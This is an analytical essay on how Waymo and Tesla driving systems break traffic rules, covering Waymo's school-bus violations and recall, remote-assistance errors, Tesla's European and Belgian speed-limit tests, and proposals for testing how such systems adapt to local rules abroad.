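NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car with no one supervising it passed a school bus that was letting students off in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The car approached from a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then steered round the front of the bus, close to the students, and drove along the bus's whole left side, past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

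Atlanta's schools counted six cases of Waymo cars ignoring stopped school buses between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In Austin, the school district had counted 19 by late November. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had a fix and whether it would stop driving during school hours, as the district had requested.

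According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo first said that the bus in Atlanta was partly blocking a driveway and that its flashing lights and stop sign were not visible to the car. That may explain why the car set off, but it explains less well why it continued past the front and left side of the bus, where the lights and stop arm face oncoming traffic. A human driver could also have guessed the rule from the students getting off.

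Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives a different cause for the wider problem. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Because of the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes registered as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

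In these cases the car had recognised the bus and begun to yield, but it then gave priority to a second rule, which was to keep out of the way. The German traffic code contains a similar conflict between priority on a motorway and the duty to let cars merge. Waymo's repair ranked staying put for a school bus above keeping out of the way. More recordings of people waiting for buses might not have helped, because the fault lay in how the parts of the system worked together. The filing does not specify whether the new prediction method came from training or from hand-written code, so the case is weak evidence about what a policy can learn from data alone.

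The ranking fault also cannot explain every violation. Waymo says the fault first appeared in the August release, which reached most cars in mid-September, but Atlanta's count began in May. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than half of the 25 violations the two districts had counted by late November. Some of the other violations may never have led to a citation, but some probably had another cause.

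The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo had also been making its cars more "confidently assertive", for instance by letting them cross a double line to pass a stopped delivery truck. The Atlanta videos show a Waymo crossing a double yellow line at least three times. The change may have contributed, since passing a school bus requires similar steering to passing a parked truck, but this is a guess because the recall report does not mention it.

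### Violations after the fix

Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It said publicly that its cars now did better than human drivers near school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The Austin district disagreed in a memo of 20 November, which listed five violations since 5 November, when Waymo had written that the updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, but that no longer explains the later violations. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) dates the district's 20th citation to 1 December, and four more violations followed by 12 January.

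In early December the district lent Waymo its car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo told a local station that it and the district had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026)). This suggests Waymo still saw perception as part of the problem and wanted more examples to address it.

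Waymo refused to suspend its service during school hours. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what rule a company should use to decide whether to keep driving when it has proof that its software commits moving violations. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

### A wrong answer from a person

The best-described violation occurred on 12 January 2026, two months after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue regulations, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

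Shortly before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through-lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. An empty oncoming Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car drove past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

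The car's perception was good enough to make it stop, but evidently not good enough to resolve the situation without help. The car must also have treated the signals as important, since it sent a query about them. The clearest error was the agent's answer, but Waymo's engineers had decided that a single "No" could release the car. They could have made it wait until the bus moved off or the signals stopped, which would normally take a minute or two. Letting the car go too early puts children at risk. Six weeks earlier, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance near school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

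A recording of this scene used to train an imitation learning policy would have contained five examples of human drivers passing the bus and, apart from the Waymo's own short stop, none of waiting. Four of the five had already passed when the Waymo moved. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that they influenced the car, but a policy that copies surrounding traffic, as in Mobileye's example, would have passed the bus too.

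### Did the repair hold?

Austin's violations became less frequent after the fix, but they did not stop. The district counted 19 in roughly 13 weeks of school before 20 November, or about 1.5 a week. It counted five more in the next six or so weeks of school, up to 12 January, or 0.8 a week. If the old rate had continued, a drop this large would occur by chance about one time in eight. The NTSB also began looking into a violation on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

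On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a recall query, which examines whether a repair was adequate, because it said most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025. The query is not a finding that the repair failed. The year after the fix contained almost three times as many school weeks as the autumn before it, so more than half of the incidents could have come afterwards even if the fix had cut the weekly rate by 60%. NHTSA treats the totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate how the rate changed.

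According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. Schools were open for about 20 weeks of that time. At 0.8 citations a week, Austin alone would have issued about 16. If Waymo's statement is complete and its cars kept driving during school hours, a change it made around March worked much better than the November fix, but the company has not publicly explained what it changed. The case suggests that engineers can largely remove this kind of fault, but that their first diagnosis was incomplete.

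### Traffic lights without power

Remote assistance also caused trouble in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when its answers came too late. A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers, and many traffic lights went dark. Drivers in California must treat a junction with dark lights as an all-way stop, but many Waymo cars stopped and stayed where they were, blocking other traffic. The company suspended its service that evening.

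Three days later, Waymo said that its cars already treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm their decisions, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Waymo planned to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

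By this account, the cars had the right rule and mostly applied it. The safeguard failed because a power cut affects the whole fleet at once. Suppose 500 cars each reach a dark traffic light every three minutes, and one in five requests help. That makes about 33 requests a minute, and if each takes half a minute to answer, they occupy about 17 people full time. On an ordinary day, the same fleet might need almost nobody to do this. Calculations about the long tail usually treat rare situations, such as a loose horse on the road, as separate events, and that assumption fails in a power cut.

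Waymo planned to give its cars an additional input, not just more examples of dark traffic lights. The plan also reduced the cars' reliance on human confirmation, so they would have to make more decisions correctly on their own. Three weeks later, a mistaken human answer sent one of the cars past the bus in Austin.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

Tesla's supervised system is closer to learning from data alone than Waymo's, and the rules it has broken are more basic. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (Sina, 2026, republished from Xinhua) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 people injured. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving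 tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that the agency was examining 62 complaints by December.

Some owners complained that the system misread the traffic light, others that it did not stop completely. The published totals do not separate perception failures, where the car misreads the light, from driving policy failures, where it reads the light correctly and still goes. Another NHTSA inquiry deals more directly with perception. It concerns crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, and is the one the agency upgraded in 2026, as Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains.

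Several of the red-light incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA noted in its opening summary that Tesla had since acted to address the problem there. An average crash rate hides local faults like this one. It is not public whether Tesla added training examples from Joppa or corrected the problem some other way.

Tesla's general defence is that it tells drivers to supervise the system and be ready to intervene. Many drivers in the reported incidents said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla updated its software in the week the inquiry opened, but did not describe the update as a fix for these faults.

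A Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man, and Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). The record does not show whether the system was Full Self-Driving, which is meant to stop at stop signs, or Autopilot, whose basic version only keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. The crash would be evidence about how a learned policy handles stop signs only if Full Self-Driving was on.

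There is less evidence about Tesla's driverless taxis. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three social media videos as support. The agency has not yet decided whether the petition has merit.

### Repairs that keep the car away

Waymo has also dealt with failures by restricting where its cars go. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 vehicles because the software could let them enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. It had no final remedy yet, so it temporarily changed the scope of the cars' operations (NHTSA, 2026). A month earlier it had recalled 3,791 vehicles that might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. As an interim remedy, it tightened weather limits and updated the cars' maps (NHTSA,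 2026).

Such measures can reduce the danger within days, faster than collecting examples and retraining a network, but they do not show that the cars have learned to recognise a closed road or deep water. If a company later lifts the restriction, the cars' behaviour in those places will be a better test of that.

### From incidents to rates

The Austin police compared Waymo's 24 violations with more than 7,000 by all drivers. If both counts cover the same period, Waymo's cars committed about one in 290 of the violations. They did better than other drivers only if they made up more than one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had met one, but the public documents do not contain the answer. Outsiders therefore cannot check Peña's claim that Waymo is "superior to human drivers" near school buses, though it may be true.

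People often break this rule. State school transport directors estimate 42 million violations a year nationwide, based on surveys. Matching the average driver would therefore be a low standard, and parents who see a driverless car pass their child's bus are unlikely to accept it.

Austin's police noted that about 98% of people cited in the first semester were not cited again, whereas Waymo was cited two dozen times. This difference is weak evidence that people learn from a fine and the software does not. If 7,000 violations fell at random on half a million drivers, more than 99% of those caught would be caught only once, even if nobody learned anything. Waymo's cars also share software and together meet far more buses than any one person does. The district has better evidence that fines work, because violations fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to just over 7,000 after it installed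 cameras. For Waymo, the relevant comparison is its violation rate before and after each software change.

That comparison was possible in Austin because all 519 of the district's buses carry cameras. Few junctions where two lanes narrow to one have similar cameras, and a driver who has to brake for a car that merges out of turn is unlikely to report it. The published summaries of the federal inquiries into Waymo's school-bus violations and Tesla's red-light violations describe no failure at a roundabout or a zipper merge. The closest documented cases are the 77 roundabout tests that Tesla's supervised system failed in Europe. The absence of complaints is poor evidence that the cars merge correctly. To find out, someone would have to film a junction and count how many cars took their turn and how many did not.

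## Moving a driving system to another country

When a company takes a driving system abroad, most of the driving stays the same. Cars brake and steer as they did at home, and other drivers still try not to crash. But the signs, the right-of-way rules and sometimes the side of the road people drive on are different. Each move is therefore a natural experiment that helps separate general driving skill from knowledge of local rules. The experiment is messy because companies often add local recordings, maps and code at the same time, and most of the published figures come from the companies themselves.

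### Tesla and China's bus lanes

Tesla released driver assistance for city streets to owners in China in February 2025. A month earlier, Musk had told investors that China did not let Tesla export video from its cars and that the US government did not let it train the system in China. Engineers instead used a simulator and public internet videos of Chinese streets and signs. Elluswamy's "zero China data" therefore probably means no data from Tesla's own cars there.

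Musk also named bus lanes as one of the biggest difficulties, because many are closed to cars only at certain hours and drivers caught on camera are fined automatically. After the release, news outlets reported that some owners had received several fines, including some for driving in bus lanes. The reports did not count the bus lanes that the cars had handled correctly, so they give no failure rate.

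Traffic rules that apply only at certain hours are hard to learn from video unless the network receives the time of day and can read the sign, since the same lane may be legal to use at eleven in the morning and illegal at eight. In March 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese technology company Baidu had sent engineers to Tesla's Beijing office to help connect Baidu's map data, including lane markings and traffic signals, to Tesla's software, so at least part of the attempted remedy was a better map.

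### Wayve's 500 hours

Wayve has published the clearest figure for how little local data a driving system can need in a new country. In March 2025 it announced that its British-trained system had needed 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks, to approach its British performance. According to Automotive World, the skills it learned included turning right on red and merging onto freeways. Two publications made stronger claims than Wayve did. UKTN (2025) described the American results as equivalent to the British ones, and EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* described them as "parity".

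At 25 mph, 500 hours is 12,500 miles, roughly what an average American drives in a year. It is 25 times LeCun's figure for a teenager's practice, but very little compared with the thousands of hours in the scaling studies. The system also had to switch to the other side of the road. If Wayve's measure of performance is fair, this is good evidence that most driving skill carries over. Wayve also found that training on British, American and German data together improved driving in every region more than training on local data did, which suggests that much of the driving experience from each country is useful in the others.

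The result is weaker evidence about uncommon rules. At the rate assumed earlier, 500 hours of driving contain three or four side-by-side arrivals at a narrowing roundabout, which is too few to affect an overall performance score. The same 500 hours probably contain hundreds of chances to turn right on red.

Wayve then opened test centres in Stuttgart and in Yokohama, Japan. GTAI's *British AI Automated Driving Firm Expands to Germany* (2025) describes the Stuttgart work as driver assistance that does not rely on high-definition maps. Traffic keeps left in Japan, as in Britain, but keeps right in Germany. Comparing how many hours of local driving the system needed in each country would help to show how much of the training was for changing sides and how much was for learning new signs and customs. Wayve's "zero-shot" drives in more than 500 cities can't be used for this, because a city can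 be new to the system even if it has already trained elsewhere in the same country.

### What Tesla added for Europe

Tesla collected much more local data than Wayve. Trained operators manually drove 3.1 million km in Europe, about half of it on motorways, to produce labelled training examples. At an average of 60 km/h, that is 52,000 hours, or roughly a hundred times Wayve's American data. Tesla does not report how the system drove in Europe before this training, so we cannot tell from its European results how much of what it learned in America carried over.

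The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of examination. According to The Next Web (2026), the system had to meet over 400 requirements. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that RDW carried out more than 1,000 of its own test runs and checked how Tesla had collected its data. Electrek (2026) quotes RDW as saying that the European software "differs substantially" from the American version, and RDW wrote that the two are "NOT comparable". Outsiders do not know how much of the difference lies in training and how much in code or settings, so Dutch results do not directly test the American network.

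RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents". Tesla's published rate for its manually driven cars in Europe implies about four major collisions over that distance. If "relevant incidents" includes all major collisions, this is a good start for the car and its supervising driver together.

Tesla's most detailed evidence about traffic rules comes from its tests on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Tesla had not trained the system on these routes, but had trained it on data from human driving in at least five of the six countries. A test counted as failed only if the safety driver intervened. By that measure, the system passed more than 99% of over 230,000 tests. Of the failures, 74 were at roundabouts.

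Tesla's daytime failures were unevenly distributed across six groups of results, apparently one for each city. In one group, the system failed 58 of 291 bus-lane tests, compared with 3 of 556 in the other five combined. Judging by the counts, each run of that route probably included three bus lanes, so one confusing lane might explain all 58 failures. Similarly, one group had 29 of the 45 daytime failures at roundabouts but only 13% of the tests.

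### Thirty kilometres an hour in Brussels

A small independent test had less favourable results. *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, drove about 400 km around Brussels with Tesla's system in July 2026. The car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches with a 30 km/h limit, and averaged 44 km/h on those 16. With so few stretches, the true share could be anywhere from about 38% to 72%, but even 38% is high.

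Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports that the Tesla often displayed the 30 km/h sign correctly, then switched the displayed limit to 50 a few seconds later without passing another sign. An ordinary sign-recognition system in a Citroën C3 gave the right limit throughout, so the signs were readable. The testers used the standard mode and had switched off the option to exceed the limit, so an aggressive setting did not cause the speeding.

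A zone sign applies until another sign ends the zone, so a driver has to remember it past several junctions. Tesla's system combines camera images with map data, according to Claims Journal (2026). An outdated map or a default limit for built-up areas may have overridden the sign. If so, more recordings of Belgian drivers would not correct the fault. The system may also have copied its speed from recordings, since people drive at 44 km/h in such zones too, but that would not explain the wrong number on the screen.

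The system had more trouble on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to overtake cyclists. Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) found that it did not recognise the 30 km/h limit on any cycle street in the test, and that it repeatedly tried to overtake. The test also found that the system's general caution around cyclists had carried over to Belgium: it was generally careful and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way to them.

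Belgian officials had known that such streets might be a problem. Before approval, they tested the system over 5,000 km in situations that differ from those on Dutch roads, including cycle streets, trams and supplementary signs, according to EVwire. The Flemish mobility minister, Annick De Ridder, said that access to RDW's test data had made a shortened test possible, Belga News Agency reports. She approved the system despite internal safety warnings, according to OECD's *Tesla FSD Approved in Flanders Despite Safety Warnings and Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage.

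The network in a customer's car does not retrain itself after a mistake, although after Johanna.be's report a spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry called the software "a learning system" that adapts over time. Tesla has to train a new version, and in Europe a vehicle authority has to accept it. A fault in Brussels can therefore remain for weeks or months even if Tesla has the data to correct it.

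### Merging in turn in Queensland

The only independent road test cited here that describes a zipper merge comes from Australia, where traffic keeps left. Researchers at the University of Queensland used a Tesla with the supervised system every day for more than three months (Zheng, 2026, *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days*). They recorded over 500 safety-critical events, in which they had to intervene or the system revealed an important limitation. They intervened on every trip.

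At one merge, neither the Tesla nor the other car, presumably driven by a human, slowed down, and the Tesla's driver had to take over. This is the outcome in the yielding game where both cars go. Under Queensland's rule for merges without lane markings, the car behind should have given way, but Zheng does not say which car that was. Zheng also reports that the system often struggled at complex roundabouts, but does not say how many attempts it made or what went wrong.

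In school zones, where lower speed limits apply only at certain times, the researchers had to intervene in more than 90% of cases. Once, the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, long after it had ended. Like the Chinese bus lanes, these zones require the driver to combine a sign with the time. In Brussels, the driver had to combine the present scene with a sign from several junctions back. The three failures involve very different rules, but in each one the driver needs information that is missing from the current view of the road.

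The table compares Tesla's own results in Europe with these independent tests.

| Situation | Tesla's tests in six European cities | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| School zones | 649 of 652 passed | Queensland: intervention in over 90% of cases |
| Residential zones with very low limits | 196 of 199 passed | Brussels: too fast in 42% of cases |
| Roundabouts | 6,900 of 6,974 passed | Queensland: frequent trouble at complex ones |
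| Cycle streets | No separate result | Brussels: limit never recognised, attempts to overtake |

Differences in cities, software versions and signs may explain part of the gap, but the scoring method probably explains more. A safety driver who is comfortable at 26 km/h in a 20 km/h zone does not intervene, so Tesla's test records a pass, while Johanna.be would count the same drive as a violation. Tesla's measure is a reasonable test of immediate danger but a weak test of compliance with local rules, especially those that human drivers often break.

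Tesla's list of test scenarios also includes narrow dike roads with oncoming traffic, but its summary gives no separate result for them. CleanTechnica (2026) describes a video of a Tesla on narrow Dutch roads that have no centre line, only dotted lines near each edge. When two cars meet there, both drivers usually move over the dotted lines. The Tesla tended to stay inside them, which nearly forced oncoming cars off the road, although it moved over somewhat for a wide bus. The video comes from a channel named after XPeng, a competing carmaker, and a single drive can't show how often this happens. Still, moving over the lines is a good example of a custom that a visitor can pick up by watching two or three other drivers.

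Tesla has also filmed successes. *Tesla proves Full Self Driving works by tackling Swindon Roundabout* reports that a Tesla in Britain drove three times round Swindon's Magic Roundabout, where five mini-roundabouts surround a central island. Tesla chose which drive to publish, and it has collected 182,600 miles of hand-driven data in Britain, though some of that may have come after the drive.

### The speed margin and the European vote

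Tesla has corrected one European problem by hand. Drivers could originally let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. According to Just Auto, Sweden's transport administration objected that letting automated systems do this systematically undermines the law, and recommended voting against approval unless Tesla removed the option. On 3 November 2026 RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the margin to 10% (Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). This lowered the highest permitted setting in a 30 km/h zone from 45 to 33 km/h.

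Changing that number took no training data, but it did not address the fault in Brussels. If the system wrongly treats the limit as 50 km/h, a 10% margin lets it drive at 55 km/h.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an independent road safety organisation, wants Tesla to remove the margin altogether. It argues that the UN regulation on driver assistance forbids any preset that takes a car above a speed limit it has detected, whether by 50% or 10%. It also objects to hands-free driving on ordinary roads, because people find it hard to supervise a system continuously. SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026) summarises these objections and another, that RDW has not published its test criteria or results and the EU committee that decides on approval meets in private. In June, ETSC had asked countries to wait for safety evidence from Dutch roads (Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC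 urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026)).

Tesla defends driving above the limit when the surrounding traffic does so. It examined 680 moments when its car exceeded the detected limit near other vehicles, and in 98% of them the car was no faster than the median speed of those vehicles. This supports the claim that the system keeps pace with local drivers. But the sample excludes empty streets, and in Brussels the car exceeded the limit slightly more often when no vehicle or red light held it up.

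The committee met in June and October without voting. Its draft agenda for 15 December 2026 lists the request "with possible vote", according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) also gives that as a possible date. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. The Netherlands and eleven other countries already allow the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving. Germany has said it will support approval, while France has said it will not authorise the system as it stands. If the proposal fails, the Dutch approval must end within six months, and the national approvals based on it would end too. ETSC knows of no case in which the committee has rejected a proposal under this procedure.

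National approval is weak evidence that a system follows local rules. An Estonian official told Claims Journal that speeding remained a concern, but the country had approved the system because the driver keeps final responsibility. Italy requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, while the Netherlands does not. Regulators are judging whether the car and driver are safe together, so they can approve a system that makes mistakes.

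### Waymo in London and Tokyo

Waymo has also chosen two cities where people drive on the left, Tokyo and London. In 2025, drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu began driving Waymo's cars manually in Tokyo to record and map the streets. That October, Waymo announced plans to offer driverless rides in London in 2026. Waymo didn't say in either announcement how many hours of local driving the system would need, and its crash comparison covers only American cities.

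If Waymo's maps mark the direction of travel and the yield lines, the network does not have to learn them from local examples. A good safety record in London would then mainly be evidence of how well Waymo prepares a city.

### A human driver abroad

A British driver who hires a car in France normally gets no supervised practice first. The driver already knows what a roundabout is for, and so can adjust hundreds of later decisions after being told once that traffic keeps right and goes round roundabouts anticlockwise. The driver can also read about priority from the right before leaving home. To give a driving system the same advantage, engineers would have to connect its knowledge of written rules to its driving. Tests of language-based models have not yet shown that this works reliably.

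Visiting drivers also make mistakes. They look the wrong way before pulling out, and many tourists in Italy get fines for entering streets that are closed to outside traffic at certain hours. A few bus-lane fines in China therefore don't prove that Tesla's system adapted worse than a foreign driver would have. Nobody has compared the violations of visiting drivers and a newly arrived system on the same streets.

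People usually correct themselves quickly once they notice a mistake. For three months, the Queensland researchers' car weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge, and a human driver would probably have stopped doing that much sooner. But when Tesla corrects a fault, the update can reach every compatible car in the country, while each new tourist has to learn the Italian signs individually.

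### A country held out of training

A stronger test would exclude one country from the training data. Researchers would choose routes there with roundabouts, junctions with priority from the right, and lanes that end. Observers who know the local law would count each situation in which a rule applied and each violation, including those that did not make the safety driver intervene. The researchers could then add 50, 500 and 5,000 hours of local recordings, leaving the maps and software unchanged, and repeat the routes after each step. A separate version could receive the country's traffic code but no local recordings. Visiting human drivers would set the standard for "human-level" on the same routes.

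Such a test would need about 430 encounters with a rule before the change and another 430 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 10% to 5%. A few cars could collect these within weeks if their routes focused on places where the rule applies.

A simpler test is possible at the border between Belgium and the Netherlands. Dutch cycle streets look similar to Belgian ones, but Dutch law does not ban cars from overtaking cyclists there. If a car overtakes when it is safe on the Dutch side but stays behind the cyclist on the Belgian side, it has either learned the rule or received it from a map. Repeating the drive with the map's country label switched would show which of the two happened.
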